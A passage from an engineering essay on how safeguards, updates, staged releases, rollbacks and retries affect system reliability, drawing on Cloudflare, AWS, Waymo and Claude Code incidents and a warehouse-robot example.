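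Perrow's warning about added protections still applies. After the November outage, Cloudflare began replacing risky manual work with automation. In *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, Tuber and Trumic (2026) describe a new clean-up task that requested a list of customer address blocks awaiting deletion. A mistake in the request made the server return every customer block, and the task started deleting them. It withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in the 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. Engineers had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not a program making the same changes by itself.

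### What published failures leave out

These cases show that protective mechanisms can cause outages, but not that they cause more than they prevent. Suppose a service would have 100 outages without a backup. The backup prevents 99 of them, fails to prevent one, and causes one new outage. Outsiders then see two outages, one of them caused by the backup, although the backup has reduced the total from 100 to two.

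Operators also choose what to publish. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when a failure has broad and significant effects on customers. Waymo's account of the power cut gave the number of signals its cars had crossed but not the number of times they had stopped. In January, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company still hadn't given the figures. SFCTA notes that in March Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

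The warehouse's engineers can collect better evidence about their own system. They should log every time a monitor, backup or retry takes effect, even if nothing goes wrong afterwards, and record whether it was needed. After a year, they could compare the collisions and stoppages these safeguards prevented with those the safeguards caused.

### What an update invalidates

Suppose the supplier offers a new version of robot B's detector that misses fewer obstacles. The old assurance case doesn't automatically cover it, but the engineers don't have to repeat everything:

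| Evidence | After the detector changes |
|---|---|
| Bounds that a verifier proved for the old network | Invalid, so run the verifier again on the new file |
| Proof that the brakes act within 200 milliseconds of a picture | Valid if the new detector still answers within 100 milliseconds on the robot's own computer |
| Proof that the robot stops in time if the monitor's sensors report an obstacle | Valid if the monitor uses none of the detector's output |
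| The planner's rate of driving at obstacles | Invalid, because the planner may depend on the old detector's errors |
| Tests of the monitor's separate sensors | Valid for the same obstacles, but the planner may now drive at different ones |
| Counts of joint misses with another detector | Invalid |
| Hours without a collision | Evidence about the old robot only |

A contract between modules therefore saves work after an update as well as before release. Engineers should label each piece of evidence with the exact versions of the models, software and settings it covers, so that a program can list the evidence that a change invalidates.

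They can also run the new detector on recorded pictures before it controls anything. This shows where its outputs differ from the old detector's, but not what would have happened next. If the new detector would have made the robot turn left where it actually turned right, the later pictures show an aisle the robot would not have entered.

Small changes to language models need the same care. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent in spring 2026 to three separate changes. In one, engineers meant to clear the agent's earlier reasoning once, after an hour without use, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn. The agent kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its choices. Human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not reveal the bug.

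Another change added a short instruction to keep answers brief. Several weeks of tests showed no harm, and Anthropic released it on 16 April. A broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction four days later. Such drops are hard to detect. If an agent completes 70% of its tasks, engineers need about 3,800 independent tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 67%, at the usual 5% significance level.

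### Staged release

Releasing an update to a few robots first limits the harm it can do. Suppose an update makes each robot drive at an obstacle once every ten hours, and engineers need two hours to notice the problem and restore the old version. They should expect about 20 such mistakes in that time if 100 robots have the update, but only 0.4 if two do.

Cloudflare now releases most internal configuration changes through a program that sends each change to a small share of the network, monitors errors and automatically reverses the change if errors increase. The company expects this would have stopped the November file before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic.

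A trial on two robots is less likely to find rare faults. The old planner made 80 mistakes in 10,000 hours, so two robots would make about three in a week. If an update doubled that rate, they would make about five, and the difference could easily be chance. A small trial also can't reveal a jam that forms only with 20 robots, or a queue that forms only in a power cut. Waymo's requests for confirmation, for example, had worked while the fleet was smaller. Engineers should therefore pause the rollout at several fleet sizes, make each stage long enough to reveal slow faults (the bug in Claude Code appeared only after an hour's break), and simulate unusual events separately.

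### Going back to the old version

Automatic rollback works only if the old version is ready to run and its data is still compatible. Tuber and Trumic report that in the February outage, stopping the faulty task didn't restore the deleted settings, and the last customers waited more than four hours longer. Different customers had lost different things, and the system that would have restored a saved state wasn't yet in use. For robot B, engineers should save the detector and planner as a pair, because an old detector may not work safely with a planner trained on the new one. Rolling back an agent also can't recall an order that a supplier has already shipped.

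Engineers should choose in advance what happens if a new file is unusable. Cloudflare first tries the last version that worked. If there isn't one, some services keep running with reduced functions and others refuse requests. An old list of bot features is probably good enough for an hour, but yesterday's warehouse map may be missing a new shelf. A robot with a faulty map should slow down and rely on its own sensors, or stop clear of the crossings.

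Limiting how fast a system can change gives people time to react. Cloudflare plans to halt changes automatically if too many address blocks disappear at once, and AWS is limiting how much capacity a health check can remove. If the warehouse agent tries to cancel more than five orders in an hour, the gateway could block further cancellations until someone reviews them.

*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses Boris Tane's proposal that agents should respond to alerts first and call a person only for problems they can't solve. Hochstein objects that this adds extremely complex automation to the system's controls. Speed helps when a fault spreads within seconds, so I would let an agent gather evidence and restore a tested version, but not delete data or write new settings without approval.

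### Limiting retries

Repeating a failed request helps when the fault is brief, but makes an overload worse. If an agent tries a request three times, the gateway tries each of those three times, and the stock database's software does the same, one order can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts. The extra attempts reach the database when it is already overloaded. Retransmissions worsened congestion on the internet in the same way in 1986.

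Engineers should allow only one layer to retry, cap the number of attempts, and lengthen the wait before each new attempt, adding some randomness so that the robots don't all retry at once. The receiving program should discard expired requests. It should also accept less new work as its queue grows, one of the changes AWS promised after its outage. Engineers then need to test a restart with every robot disconnected, because AWS's server manager worked in normal operation but collapsed during recovery.

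### Removing protections

A protection can outlast its purpose. Waymo kept confirmation requests it had introduced when its fleet was small, and Railway kept an old route that bypassed its undo period. Each mechanism should therefore have an owner, a record of the disturbance it handles and a review date. Rare use isn't enough reason to remove a mechanism, because an emergency stop may be essential even if nobody has needed it for years.

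Engineers also need evidence before they remove a mechanism. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo can now tell its cars about a regional outage, so they don't have to ask for help at dark signals. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check that might have caught a dangerous decision. We can't tell from the 7,000 crossings whether this is safe, because Waymo hasn't published how many of them a person confirmed. The warehouse's engineers could remove a similar check in simulation first, then on two robots, and count both the wrong decisions the check would have stopped and the minutes saved by removing it.
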